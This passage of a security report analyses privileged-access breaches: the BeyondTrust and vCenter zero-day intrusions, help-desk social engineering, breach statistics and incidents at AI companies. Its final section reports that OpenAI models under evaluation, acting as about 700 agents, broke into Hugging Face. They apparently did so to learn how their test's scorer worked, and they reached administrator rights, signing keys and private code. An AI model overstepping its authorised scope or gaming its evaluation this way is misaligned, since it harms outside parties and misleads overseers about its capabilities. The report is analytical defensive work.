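Published accounts disagree about how the attackers got in. BeyondTrust blamed another company's application and the stolen key, while Rapid7 and Help Net Security wrote that the attackers breached the Treasury through zero-days in BeyondTrust's software. BeyondTrust found two flaws in its own products during the investigation. One of them works only for an attacker who already has administrative privileges, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products*. Someone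 who had just reset an administrator's password would have those privileges, so the intruder may have used this flaw later. The disagreement matters to customers because they can patch a flaw in the product but can do nothing about a key that the supplier keeps.

### The flaw of February 2026

In February 2026 BeyondTrust disclosed another flaw, which let anyone who could reach an unpatched system run commands on it without logging in. This time the company had no report of an attack. The security company Hacktron found this flaw with AI agents that look for variants of known flaws, as its founders describe in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* (Jaiswal and Pedhapati, 2026).

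BeyondTrust (2026) had fixed all its hosted systems by 2 February, four days before the public notice. Self-hosted customers had to install the patch themselves unless they had turned on automatic updates. Jaiswal and Pedhapati counted about 11,000 copies of Remote Support exposed to the internet, about 8,500 of them self-hosted. They withheld the technical details to give these customers time to patch.

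The Hacker News' *Researchers Observe In-the-Wild Exploitation of BeyondTrust CVSS 9.9 Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks the week after the disclosure. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw probing for the flaw less than 24 hours after a working example of the attack became public. A single address accounted for 86% of the probing it had seen at that point. Later, according to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at Palo Alto Networks confirmed targets in finance, law, healthcare, higher education and technology, and saw attackers installing backdoors.

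Two more flaws followed in the login system that Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access share. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access* (2026) reported that hosted customers received the fixes automatically on 21 April, while self-hosted customers again had to apply them themselves.

### The zero-day in the appliance

The next attack began on 29 August 2026, when attackers exploited a flaw that BeyondTrust did not yet know about (Greig, 2026, *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*). BeyondTrust got its first hint on 27 September, when an attack on another supplier's appliances became public and the company began checking its own product for a similar weakness. Google-owned Mandiant also warned BeyondTrust of a possible flaw. BeyondTrust's engineers then traced the problem back to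 the August attack.

The company released a patch on 8 October and disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-102764, a week later. Attackers had been able to use the flaw for at least 40 days before the patch.

Infosecurity Magazine (2026), summarising Google's account, reported that the intruders began with the limited user account that runs the appliance's web pages and from there gained root. Root access exposed every credential that the appliance stored or passed on. Encrypting the stored passwords gives little protection against someone who controls the whole machine, because the appliance must be able to read them to supply them to other systems on a technician's behalf.

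The intruders tried to collect these credentials with BeyondTrust's administrative tool for managing them. Greig wrote that they "found a way to get every credential the appliance stored", but Infosecurity Magazine described only an attempt. The two articles don't make clear how many passwords the intruders took, so a victim has to assume they took them all.

The intruders also had a way to reach internal machines without stealing a password. The appliance keeps a list of computers that technicians may connect to, along with each technician's permissions. The intruders changed the permissions of an account they controlled from "No Access" to "Administrator", which allowed it to start a remote session on any computer on the list. Such a session would probably have looked like ordinary support work on the target computer. A rule requiring a colleague's approval would not have helped much if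 the appliance enforced it, because the intruders could have changed that setting too.

The intruders used Remote Support's file-transfer feature to copy internal documents from a user's desktop, including software inventories. An intruder can use such an inventory to learn which other products the company runs. They also altered files that survive a restart or configuration reset, and deleted operating system, web server and application logs.

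Google advised victims to preserve the evidence and then rebuild the appliance from a clean, patched copy. It also told them to end all support sessions and to change credentials "in dependency order". The order matters because one credential may protect others. If a company stores a new database password in a vault that the intruder can still open, the intruder can read the new password too.

Google recommended blocking incoming connections at the company's firewall rather than in the appliance's own settings, which an intruder with root access could change back. Companies should also keep copies of the logs outside the appliance, because such an intruder could alter those too.

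BeyondTrust withheld the technical details of the flaw while customers were still patching, and with good reason. Google says the group behind the attack tends to use a new flaw against a few chosen targets, then attacks widely once the flaw becomes public. But attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying its patch. BeyondTrust noted that in 2025 the same group studied a patch for an Ivanti product and worked out how to attack unpatched systems. Secrecy therefore helps only for a limited time, and meanwhile outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw resembles the one from February or how BeyondTrust missed it.

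### What the name Armory Castle means

Google calls the group Armory Castle, formerly UNC5221. Help Net Security's *Google changes how it names cyber threat actors* (2026) explains that "Castle" marks a group Google believes to be Chinese, so using the name repeats that attribution.

Google and Mandiant describe Armory Castle as a state-sponsored group that collects intelligence over long periods. Its targets include governments, law firms, software companies and the outsourcing companies that work for them. That pattern fits espionage, but Cyber Security 360's *VMware vCenter, zero-day sfruttata da settembre* (2026) points out that the attribution is an intelligence assessment, not public proof that a government was responsible. BeyondTrust endorsed the assessment, but its endorsement adds little unless the company has separate evidence.

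Different groups may have broken into BeyondTrust's products in 2024 and 2026. Rapid7 attributed the Treasury breach to a Chinese group called Silk Typhoon, and some analysts have used that name for UNC5221. But Google did not consider the two groups to be the same, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google and Mandiant. Security firms see different victims, so they rarely group attackers in exactly the same way.

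### From BeyondTrust into vCenter

In one intrusion that Google and Mandiant investigated, Armory Castle got in through the BeyondTrust flaw. According to Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026), the group then moved from the BeyondTrust appliance to internal Linux appliances that had no security monitoring software. From there it could connect to VMware vCenter, where a second zero-day gave it an administrator's session without a password.

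The intruders were already on the victim's internal network, so keeping vCenter off the public internet would not have prevented the attack. Limiting connections to a few administrators' machines would have been a better defence. TechRadar's *VMware tells users to patch critical security flaws now* (2026) reported that Broadcom, which owns VMware, offered no official workaround but said network restrictions could reduce the risk.

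The group used its session to create a new administrator account. It also copied vCenter's directory database, which contains the key vCenter uses to sign login tokens.

After someone logs in, vCenter issues a token that identifies the user and signs it with this key. Other parts of the system accept the token if the signature is correct. Anyone who has the signing key can create a valid token for any user without being asked for a password or a security key. The session cookies stolen from Okta's support files each represented one user and expired, whereas a stolen signing key can produce tokens for any user until the company replaces it.

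The key is also harder to notice than the new account, which another administrator might spot in the user list and delete. Help Net Security reported that the group had a tool that can forge tokens, while IT-Administrator's *Admin ohne Passwort* (2026) reported that the group forged them. Either way, Broadcom's patch closes the flaw but doesn't stop a stolen key from working.

The group then logged in to the servers that run the virtual machines. It read the disk of a virtual Windows server and copied the Active Directory database, which holds scrambled versions of users' passwords. It did not need an account on the Windows server because it read the disk through the host server. It then moved the files to the BeyondTrust appliance and probably sent them out from there.

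The dates show how little prompt patching could have done.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Build date recorded in the group's vCenter attack tool |
| 29 July | Broadcom fixes an earlier flaw in vCenter's login |
| 29 August | Attackers exploit the BeyondTrust zero-day |
| Early September | Armory Castle runs its tool against a vCenter server that already has the July patch |
| 8 October | BeyondTrust releases its patch |
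| 15 October | BeyondTrust and Google disclose the BeyondTrust flaw |
| 19 November | Broadcom fixes the vCenter zero-day |
| 24 November | Broadcom fixes another flaw in the same vCenter component |

The build date is weak evidence by itself because a programmer can alter it, but Mandiant says it has other evidence that the group knew of the vCenter zero-day before 29 July. The victim had installed the July patch, but the group's tool used a different flaw. iTnews' *VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw* (2026) reported that four separate parties had told Broadcom about the flaw it fixed on 24 November. Broadcom did not say whether anyone had exploited it.

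Broadcom's advisory of 19 November did not mention the attacks exploiting the zero-day either, although it credited Mandiant with finding the flaw. An administrator who read only the advisory would have known to install the patch but not to look for an intruder. Google published its findings the same day and told customers to do both.

Google and Mandiant have not disclosed how many organisations the group attacked through vCenter, according to Clubic's *VMware : une faille critique exploitée depuis septembre*. Mandiant spoke of "multiple incidents", but the published account describes only one intrusion in detail. Investigators learn of an intrusion only when the victim notices something and calls them, or when somebody else warns the victim. Because the group deletes logs and works from machines without security software, it will have other victims that investigators don't know about. For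 the same reason, the attacks may have begun before early September, the earliest date investigators can confirm. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said that a flood of intrusions by AI agents was making quiet espionage much harder to identify.

### Reaching vCenter by telephone

Criminals have taken over vCenter without exploiting a software flaw. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes UNC3944, a group whose activity overlaps with Scattered Spider's. In 2025 UNC3944 attacked retailers, insurers and airlines to extort money. Mandiant pieced together its account of a typical attack from several investigations, so no single victim necessarily experienced every step.

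A caller phones the company's help desk, poses as an ordinary employee and uses personal details from earlier data breaches to get the password reset. The group then uses that employee's account to search shared folders and internal websites for the names of vCenter administrators, and to look for password vaults with weak access controls. The caller phones the help desk again, now posing as one of the administrators, and is more convincing because of what the group learned.

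Many companies let administrators log in to vCenter with their Active Directory password and no second factor, so the intruder can log in with the reset password. A vCenter administrator can open the vCenter server's console, restart the server and take full control of it. The group then switches off a domain controller, the server that holds the Active Directory database, and attaches its disk to an abandoned virtual machine. It copies the database and turns the domain controller back on. It then deletes the backups, encrypts the company's virtual machines and demands a ransom.

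UNC3944 and Armory Castle both took the Active Directory database from a virtual disk, where security software inside Windows could not detect them. UNC3944 used phone calls and can finish the whole attack within hours. Armory Castle used two zero-days and custom tools, and tried to remain unnoticed.

The two groups call for different defences against initial access. A phishing-resistant login on vCenter would stop an intruder who has only a reset password, provided the intruder cannot also persuade the help desk to register a new key. Mandiant advises companies to forbid password resets by phone for their most powerful accounts. Neither measure stops an attacker who exploits a flaw to bypass the login or uses a forged token in place of it.

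Encrypting the domain controller's virtual disk could help against both groups, because a copied disk would be unreadable without the encryption key. Mandiant calls this the definitive technical block, but it works only if the company keeps the key where an intruder with vCenter administrator access cannot reach it.

### Whether central access products concentrate risk

These breaches support the serious objection that central access products put so much power in one place that a single flaw can expose a whole company. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability in Beyond Trust Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access products* says that BeyondTrust's products typically face the internet by design. An attacker who breaks into one gets a way into the network and "immediate control of internal hosts" at the same time. In most of the earlier breaches in this report, an intruder had to find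 a more powerful account after getting in, which gave the defender some time. An intruder on the BeyondTrust appliance already had the credentials and the connections.

Risk is also concentrated in the supplier, since one breach there can expose many customers. In 2024, one stolen key gave access to 17 BeyondTrust customers. The company has more than 20,000 customers, including 75% of the Fortune 100, according to Rapid7, though not all of them use Remote Support.

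A vault can also run on a virtual machine that a management plane controls. Yoder and colleagues found that in at least two cases intruders had used vCenter to copy the virtual machines of important systems, including domain controllers, identity providers and password vaults. The intruders never switched these on, so the security software inside did not run, and they soon deleted the copies. Copying a vault's disk bypasses its rules for releasing passwords, such as requiring a security key and a colleague's approval. In another case the intruders logged in to a server running Secret Server, the vault product Uber used, formerly sold under the name Thycotic. They left traces consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts everything in the vault.

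Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reported that attackers were turning from consumer software to business systems and security appliances. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July 2026 N-able discovered attackers were exploiting a zero-day in its product for managing many computers centrally.

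Defenders of central products can reply that a company without one still has administrator passwords, and keeps them in worse places. The Uber intruder said that a script in a shared folder held the password to the vault. In 2026, CyberProof found files of administrator passwords in shared folders. Yoder and colleagues recorded evidence for both sides. In one case, intruders installed their malware with credentials from a PowerShell script they had read earlier, and in another they used credentials from a vault they had opened.

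Attackers also use ordinary logins far more often than zero-days. Identity compromise, such as a stolen password or token, played a part in 83% of the compromises counted in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). This supports the reply only indirectly, because the figure covers cloud systems and does not distinguish between passwords stolen from a vault and passwords found in a file.

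A central product also gives defenders one place to watch. When intruders copied a domain controller through vCenter, vCenter's logs recorded the start and end of the copying, and the deletion of the copy less than half an hour later. A company can also log who opens files on its shared drives, but it has to know which files contain passwords to pick out the entries that matter. Mandiant tells companies to manage their virtual machine servers only through vCenter, because separate logins on each server would give attackers more targets.

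That advantage depends on somebody reading the logs before the intruder deletes them. Many companies do not monitor or protect appliance logs well. According to Yoder and colleagues, companies often leave appliances out of their inventories and do not send appliance logs to the central logging system. Some intrusions lasted longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators could not establish how the group had got in.

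This evidence can't settle the question because it doesn't include a comparison of similar companies with and without a central product. The cases do suggest that scattered passwords are the easier target. An intruder with one ordinary login can find them by searching, while the August attack on BeyondTrust needed a flaw that nobody else was known to have. But attacking a central product can quickly become easier. After the February disclosure, any attacker could try to break into an unpatched appliance, and by November, according to Clubic, someone on a criminal forum was offering a supposed exploit for the vCenter flaw for $30,000.

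A company can keep a central product and still limit what one break-in exposes. Mandiant warns against running a vault, an identity provider or a backup system on the same virtual machines it protects, because an intruder who controls those machines gets all of them. It recommends a separate, closely guarded group of servers. A company can also divide its credentials between vaults, so that the vault used for everyday support does not hold the passwords for the backups. This separation slows administrators' work and gives them more systems to patch.

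Customers of hosted services can be breached too. The 17 customers that the intruder reached with BeyondTrust's key in 2024 were all hosted. Hosting did help with the February flaw, because BeyondTrust's hosted customers received the fix before the flaw became public, while thousands of self-hosted systems remained exposed until their owners patched them.

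## Incident counts and controlled tests of the defences

The attackers in the cases so far got access in very different ways. Some phoned Twitter's staff, others probably bought a password to get into Uber, and others exploited a previously unknown flaw in BeyondTrust's appliance, while Snowden and Sharp already had accounts. These cases are well known because the victims were famous or somebody published an unusual amount of detail, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers use each route. Security companies try to measure this by counting breaches every year. Some also collect the results of tests of companies' defences that use hired hackers or fake phishing messages.

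### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, gets its data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It also gathers cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns and the activity of ransomware groups, which enlarges the count but skews it towards criminals who publicise their victims.

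Exploited software flaws were the first step in 31% of the breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing was the first step in 16%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker uses an invented story to persuade the victim, as Twitter's callers did. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now tracks pretexting as a separate first step. Without that change, the new figure would have been 16%.

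Google's Mandiant, which sells breach investigations, reported similar findings. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of those intrusions, voice phishing in 11%, and access passed on by an earlier intruder in 10%. SecurityWeek reported that stolen credentials accounted for 9%.

Google Cloud arrived at a very different ranking, or rather at two of them in one report.

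| Sample | Exploited flaws | Stolen or weak credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon: about 20,000 breaches, leaving out errors and insider misuse | 31% | 13% |
| M-Trends: Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% |
| Google Cloud: Mandiant's cases in major cloud and online software services, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% |
| Google Cloud: attacks on its own customers' systems, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% |

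The last two rows probably differ because of what the customer runs. A company that rents machines from Google installs its own software on them, and attackers can scan the internet for copies with a known flaw. A company that keeps its customer records at Salesforce doesn't run the software itself, so attackers have to go after its logins and tokens. The figures also change quickly, and exploits accounted for only 2.9% of the attacks on Google's customers in the first half of 2025. Google suggested that its improved default settings had pushed attackers away from weak passwords, which may be true, but Google also has a commercial interest in customers believing it.

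Some security companies report much higher figures. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, found in its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) that weaknesses in identity, meaning logins, tokens and permissions, played a material part in nearly 90% of its investigations. This is consistent with Verizon's 13%, which counts only the first step in each breach, because a breach can involve many weaknesses. Verizon also found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in that comparison.

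### From the first login to administrator power

An intruder who has exploited a flaw in a web server usually still has to find an administrator's account. Verizon studied that stage separately in a smaller set of incidents for which it had enough technical detail. In 20% of them, the intruder extracted credentials from the memory of a Windows machine, as the intruder at Sitel did in 2022. Only 9% involved exploiting a flaw to gain greater privileges. Verizon also says that 83% did not involve such a flaw, which is inconsistent with the 9% figure, but exploiting one was uncommon by either figure.

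Prompt patching can therefore keep many intruders out, but it does much less to contain those who get in. Most intruders become administrators by using passwords, settings and permissions that the company already had in place. Armory Castle was unusual in using a second zero-day to become an administrator of vCenter.

### Insiders and suppliers

Employees and other insiders caused 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data, mostly through mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person. Verizon counted about 1,750 breaches caused by errors and 766 in which someone deliberately misused access. The motive was convenience in 60% of the misuse cases, for example when someone emailed work files home. It was money in 33%, as it was for Nickolas Sharp, and a grudge in 4%. If those proportions hold for all 766, insider theft for gain accounts for roughly one breach in a hundred.

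That is probably too low. An insider who copies files he is allowed to open may never set off an alarm, and Verizon says that changes in who contributes data explain part of the recent fall in misuse. It also says that a simple check, reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns or is dismissed, has caught numerous breaches in its data, but it gives no success rate. Such a review would not have saved Opexus's databases, which Muneeb Akhter deleted within the hour, but it might have revealed that he had copied passwords beforehand.

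Google Cloud attributed 7% of its cases in cloud and online software services to malicious insiders. The group includes North Koreans who use stolen identities to get hired as remote IT workers and earn money for their government. It also includes contractors whom criminals paid to hand over HAR files (browser recordings) deliberately made from their clients' systems. Files of the same type exposed Okta's customers in 2023.

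Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Its definition covers suppliers that hold the victim's data, suppliers connected to the victim's network, and flaws in products the victim bought, so the 48% includes much more than intrusions through a contractor, such as the one at Sitel. Most breaches that began with an exploited flaw therefore also count as third-party breaches, and the rise in their share helps to explain the rise in the third-party share. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives a third-party share of 68% for retail and 32% for healthcare.

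### How long intruders stay

Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

Kutscher thought the overall rise probably reflected attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection, but Mandiant also attributes it largely to the number of long espionage and IT-worker cases it handled. If more clients call about intrusions that typically last four months, the median rises even when every type of intrusion lasts as long as before, so the increase does not necessarily mean that companies got worse at finding intruders.

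A short dwell time can also be misleading, because intruders sometimes reveal themselves. Ransomware gangs do so when they demand money, and the Uber intruder did so by posting a message on Slack. Kutscher reported that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, someone outside the organisation told them, as 1Password and BeyondTrust told Okta.

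The longest dwell time figure comes from the espionage campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a program that intruders plant on appliances so that they can return. Yoder and colleagues put the average at 393 days, based on the intrusions Mandiant had investigated. A few very long intrusions can pull an average up, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 122-day median. Still, a typical company in the sample may have had an intruder for about a year.

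Many companies keep logs for 90 days. Such a company would lose the first ten months of records from a 393-day intrusion, including those showing how the intruder got in. Yoder and colleagues encountered this problem repeatedly. Missing records also affect every count of how breaches begin, because investigators can classify a breach only if evidence of its beginning survives. Intruders with administrator access can delete that evidence, so the yearly percentages probably underrepresent them.

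Discovery doesn't always end an intrusion. At one organisation, Mandiant found that the intruder had installed BRICKSTORM on a vCenter server after the investigation had begun. A timer kept the program silent until a date months in the future, so the intruder could have returned if the victim had relaxed after a few quiet weeks.

### How long a stolen credential is useful

In November 2026 Elastic, which sells software for monitoring computers and searching logs, published figures on infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session cookies. According to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*, Elastic examined 27 confirmed cases on its customers' computers. The attackers used the stolen data to log in an average of eight minutes after the infection.

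The sample is small and includes only computers that Elastic was already monitoring, and a few slow cases would change an average of 27 considerably. But eight minutes is much too short for some common defences to work. A vault that changes a password every night would act too late, and a security team might too. In 2022 Okta suspended the support engineer's account 70 minutes after its first alert. Palo Alto Networks reported that in its fastest cases, attackers were taking data out within 72 minutes of entry.

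In the 2026 attack that CyberProof described, the password appeared in a collection of stolen logins about five days before the intruder used it. A company that monitors markets for stolen logins may get a warning before a buyer uses a password, but not before the original thief does, since the thief can use it immediately.

Elastic also confirmed 23 cases in which attackers abused remote-management tools, which are similar to BeyondTrust's Remote Support. ScreenConnect was the most common. At least some of these cases differed from the attacks on BeyondTrust's customers because the attackers did not take over the company's administrator system. Instead, they tricked a user into installing a new copy of the tool, which connected to the attackers' own server. Patching the company's own remote-support product would not stop this, but allowing computers to run only the approved product might.

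Other secrets, by contrast, keep working for years after they are exposed. Of the passwords, keys and tokens that GitGuardian found exposed and still valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets and supplied the article, which does not give the number of secrets tested. The article also rounds the interval up to four full years, although a secret found in December 2022 had been exposed for just over three. Still, this is one of the firmer vendor figures, because whether a key works is a matter of fact.

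Google Cloud reported that in late 2025 an attacker entered an organisation's systems with AWS keys that had probably first leaked in a 2022 breach at a password management company.

GitGuardian says this is because the person who finds an exposed key seldom knows which programs will fail without it. It advises issuing a new key, putting it in a vault, switching every program over, and only then cancelling the old one. That is sensible when nobody is known to be using the leaked key. If an intruder is already logged in with it, however, this order leaves them with access until the switch is complete, so the company may have to cancel the old key first and accept an outage.

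### What the tests measured

In a phishing simulation, a company sends its staff a fake lure and counts how many fall for it. Verizon compared results from 8,395 email campaigns with those from 35 that used other channels such as phone calls and text messages. The median success rate of the non-email campaigns was 40% higher in relative terms, so if 10 people in a thousand fell for an email, 14 would fall for a call or text.

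Thirty-five campaigns is a small sample, and nobody assigned companies at random to phone or email. Companies that pay for simulated phone calls may differ from the rest, and the people who write the scripts may be better at one channel than the other. But the result is consistent with Mandiant's count, in which voice phishing led to 11% of intrusions and email phishing to 6%.

These simulations test employees, not login methods. An employee who clicks counts as a failure even if she logs in with a security key, which would give a fake login page nothing to pass on to the real one. Click rates therefore can't show how much safer a company becomes when it replaces push approvals with number matching, or number matching with security keys. The case for security keys rests on how they work and on companies' own accounts of breaches, such as Cloudflare's.

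Red teams, hackers whom a company hires to break into its own systems, come closer to a real attack. In a common exercise, the company starts them on one ordinary computer and sees how far they get. Verizon compared the techniques that red teams used to gain higher privileges with those in real incidents and in published reports on attackers.

The lists did not match well. Extracting credentials from Windows memory was among the most common techniques in the real incidents and appeared in 34% of the published reports, but it was much less prominent in the work of the red teams, who concentrated on service accounts with weak passwords and on forged login certificates. Verizon attributed the difference to how companies set up the tests. A company that fixes everything its red team found may still be open to a method that intruders use more often. It can reduce this risk by asking the team to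 repeat the techniques seen in recent incidents, as well as any others the team prefers.

Audits can reveal a similar mismatch. When Verizon's partners scanned organisations' Windows accounts, fewer than 1% of passwords in the median organisation broke the rules on length and complexity, but 4% had already appeared in a leak. Such rules don't help much against an attacker who already has the password.

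### Whether vaults and just-in-time access prevent breaches

None of these counts or tests measures whether companies with a vault or just-in-time access suffer fewer breaches. The closest evidence is Verizon's list of 157 techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges, from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Limiting privileges would help against 65% of them, better settings against 33%, better password practice against 30% and patches against about 10%.

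This list is useful for planning, but it is not a measurement. It gives a rare technique the same weight as one that intruders use every day, and "help" can mean anything from a small obstacle to a complete block. Limiting privileges also covers much more than PAM products, including controlling who can write to the Windows startup folder.

A proper comparison would be difficult but possible. If 5% of companies a year suffer a breach through a stolen administrator credential, and a vault halves that rate, researchers would have to follow about 900 companies with a vault and 900 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% of companies suffer such a breach, they would need more than 4,600 in each group. A large insurer might have that many clients.

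The harder problem is that companies choose whether to buy a vault. Those that do are probably larger and more attractive to attackers, and they may keep better logs, so they notice breaches that others miss. Comparing breach counts at companies with and without a vault could therefore make the vault look useless or even harmful. Researchers could avoid this by following companies that introduce a vault one department at a time, in random order. They could then count something more common than breaches, such as the administrator passwords a red team finds in each department.

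Until somebody does this, the argument for vaults and short-lived rights depends on reasoning about how attacks work and on cases such as Uber's. Both are good grounds for limiting standing privilege, but a company can't use them to work out how much risk it removes for its money. Vendors who quote a percentage should be able to name the comparison behind it.

### Where the cases and the figures disagree

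In the incident counts, attackers most often get in by exploiting a flaw, but most of the best-documented cases began with a deceived employee, a stolen login or an insider. Part of the reason is that some breaches get more publicity than others. An intruder who talks his way past a help desk makes a good news story, and Lapsus$ boasted to an audience of tens of thousands, while a company that was slow to install a patch has little reason to publish the details. The attacks that began in August 2026 with a flaw in BeyondTrust's appliance are closer to what is typical in the counts, though few attackers have zero-days of their own.

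Insiders also feature far more prominently in the cases than in the incident counts, but frequency is a poor measure of the harm they do. Snowden was one person, and Verizon notes that a malicious employee can sometimes do as much damage as an outside attacker, or more. An organisation with a few extremely valuable files should give more weight to insiders than their share of all breaches suggests.

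The evidence is more consistent on what companies find hard to fix. Verizon had data from a firm that monitors the cloud systems of other companies' suppliers. The suppliers fixed half of the problems with second login factors in about a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. However, only 23% of suppliers fixed every second-factor problem, while 31% fixed every password and permission problem. The difference in early progress still suggests that excessive permissions are harder to fix, because a missing second factor is easy to recognise, whereas judging whether a permission is excessive requires knowing what each person's work involves.

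Twitter fits the same pattern. It moved quickly to security keys but, according to Zatko, left broad access to production in place. Some organisations have not done even the easier part, securing logins. In another of Verizon's data sets, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without a second factor on a rented cloud computing service. The figure was 14% at Snowflake, a data storage company whose customers had suffered a wave of thefts through stolen logins. Verizon thinks those customers learned from the thefts, although the two services may also differ in how they handle logins.

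## Administrator access in incidents at AI companies

Few public cases involve administrator access to the machines that train, test or store AI models. Attackers have run their own programs on clusters whose control pages required no login, and ByteDance has accused an intern of sabotaging training runs. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator rights both there and at OpenAI.

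### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is open-source software that runs a program across a cluster of machines, and AI companies use it to train and run models. Its web dashboard shows what the cluster is doing, and the same address accepts new jobs. A job is a program, so anyone who can submit one can run code on the cluster, and for years Ray did not require a login. A stranger who could reach an exposed dashboard had much of the access that a stolen administrator password would have given, including access to the files, stored credentials and chips that Ray's own account could reach.

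Researchers reported the missing login as a flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, disputed this, arguing that Ray is meant to run users' code and that customers should keep their clusters on a trusted network. That position is coherent, since a login would not protect a cluster from a dishonest user. But it makes the cluster's security depend entirely on the network's settings, and an intruder already on the internal network can use the cluster without logging in. According to the security company Oligo, the dispute also meant that many scanning tools did not warn customers about the problem.

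In March 2024 Oligo, which sells attack-detection software, reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. They used many of the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the machines also held database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the attackers used Ray's own job system to spread from one cluster to the next. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, whether or not attackers had broken into them. Ray added a token login at about that time, but operators have to switch it on.

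### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Social media users had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

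Reuters reported the following month that ByteDance was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that he made unauthorised changes to code. No ruling appears to have been published, so the company's claim of sabotage remains unproven.

ByteDance did not publicly say that the intern was an administrator. He worked on one of its technology teams, and members of such teams normally need to run training jobs and edit shared code. If ByteDance described the sabotage accurately, it would have required little more than that, and having fewer administrators would not have prevented it. Requiring a second person to review changes to shared training code might have prevented it, and a log of who changed what would have made the accusation easier to prove or refute.

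### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands and using other software. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The attack seems to have been aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

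Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* reported that the intruder had gained control of individual machines, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Eleven days later the company published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes the same intrusion using the records of its agents.

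The agents started with access tokens that were already exposed on the internet and belonged to ordinary users, not Hugging Face administrators. One agent found 14 of these tokens in a public dataset, all for accounts that could write to Hugging Face's platform. The agents then got into the servers that process customers' datasets, eventually running code on 41 of them, and from there reached more powerful credentials.

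Hugging Face runs these servers with Kubernetes, which packages programs in units called pods. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a secondary account from trackr.live, adds details about the storage driver, which connects disks to pods.

| Credential or role | What it allowed | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary credential of one server | Reading details of that server and its pod | Tried to read the cluster's stored secrets and failed |
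| Storage driver's service accounts | Creating pods anywhere in the cluster | Gained root on servers |
| Connector credential for the cluster access tool | Administrator rights | Listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and entered other clusters |
| VPN key | Joining the internal network | Connected an outside machine and copied more data |
| Token-signing key | Creating valid login tokens | Downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
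| Source code credentials | Reading and changing private code | Downloaded four repositories and altered one, in a change that nobody merged |

The first two rows show why the rights attached to a service account matter. A GPT-5.6 agent took the temporary credential of a production server, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. The storage driver's role was far broader. A storage driver needs to attach disks, but permission to create pods throughout a cluster is close to administrator power, because anyone who creates a pod can give it access to the host machine's disk unless another rule forbids it.

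The connector credential mattered most. It belonged to the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters, and several clusters shared it. trackr.live, relaying Hugging Face's timeline, reported that the credential belonged to a Kubernetes group whose members have unrestricted rights, and that it was stored with the VPN key in a single object containing 136 keys. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face as writing that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". Delinea sells privileged access products and so benefits commercially from this lesson, but the admission is Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face also said that it had given the access tool the wrong rights.

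The two companies differ on how many clusters the intruder administered. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face said the intruder became administrator of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reported administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. A privileged pod with the machine's disk attached gives its creator control of that machine, so the companies may be describing the same events in different terms. Hugging Face ran the clusters, so it is the better source on what the credential permitted, while OpenAI had the agents' records of what they tried.

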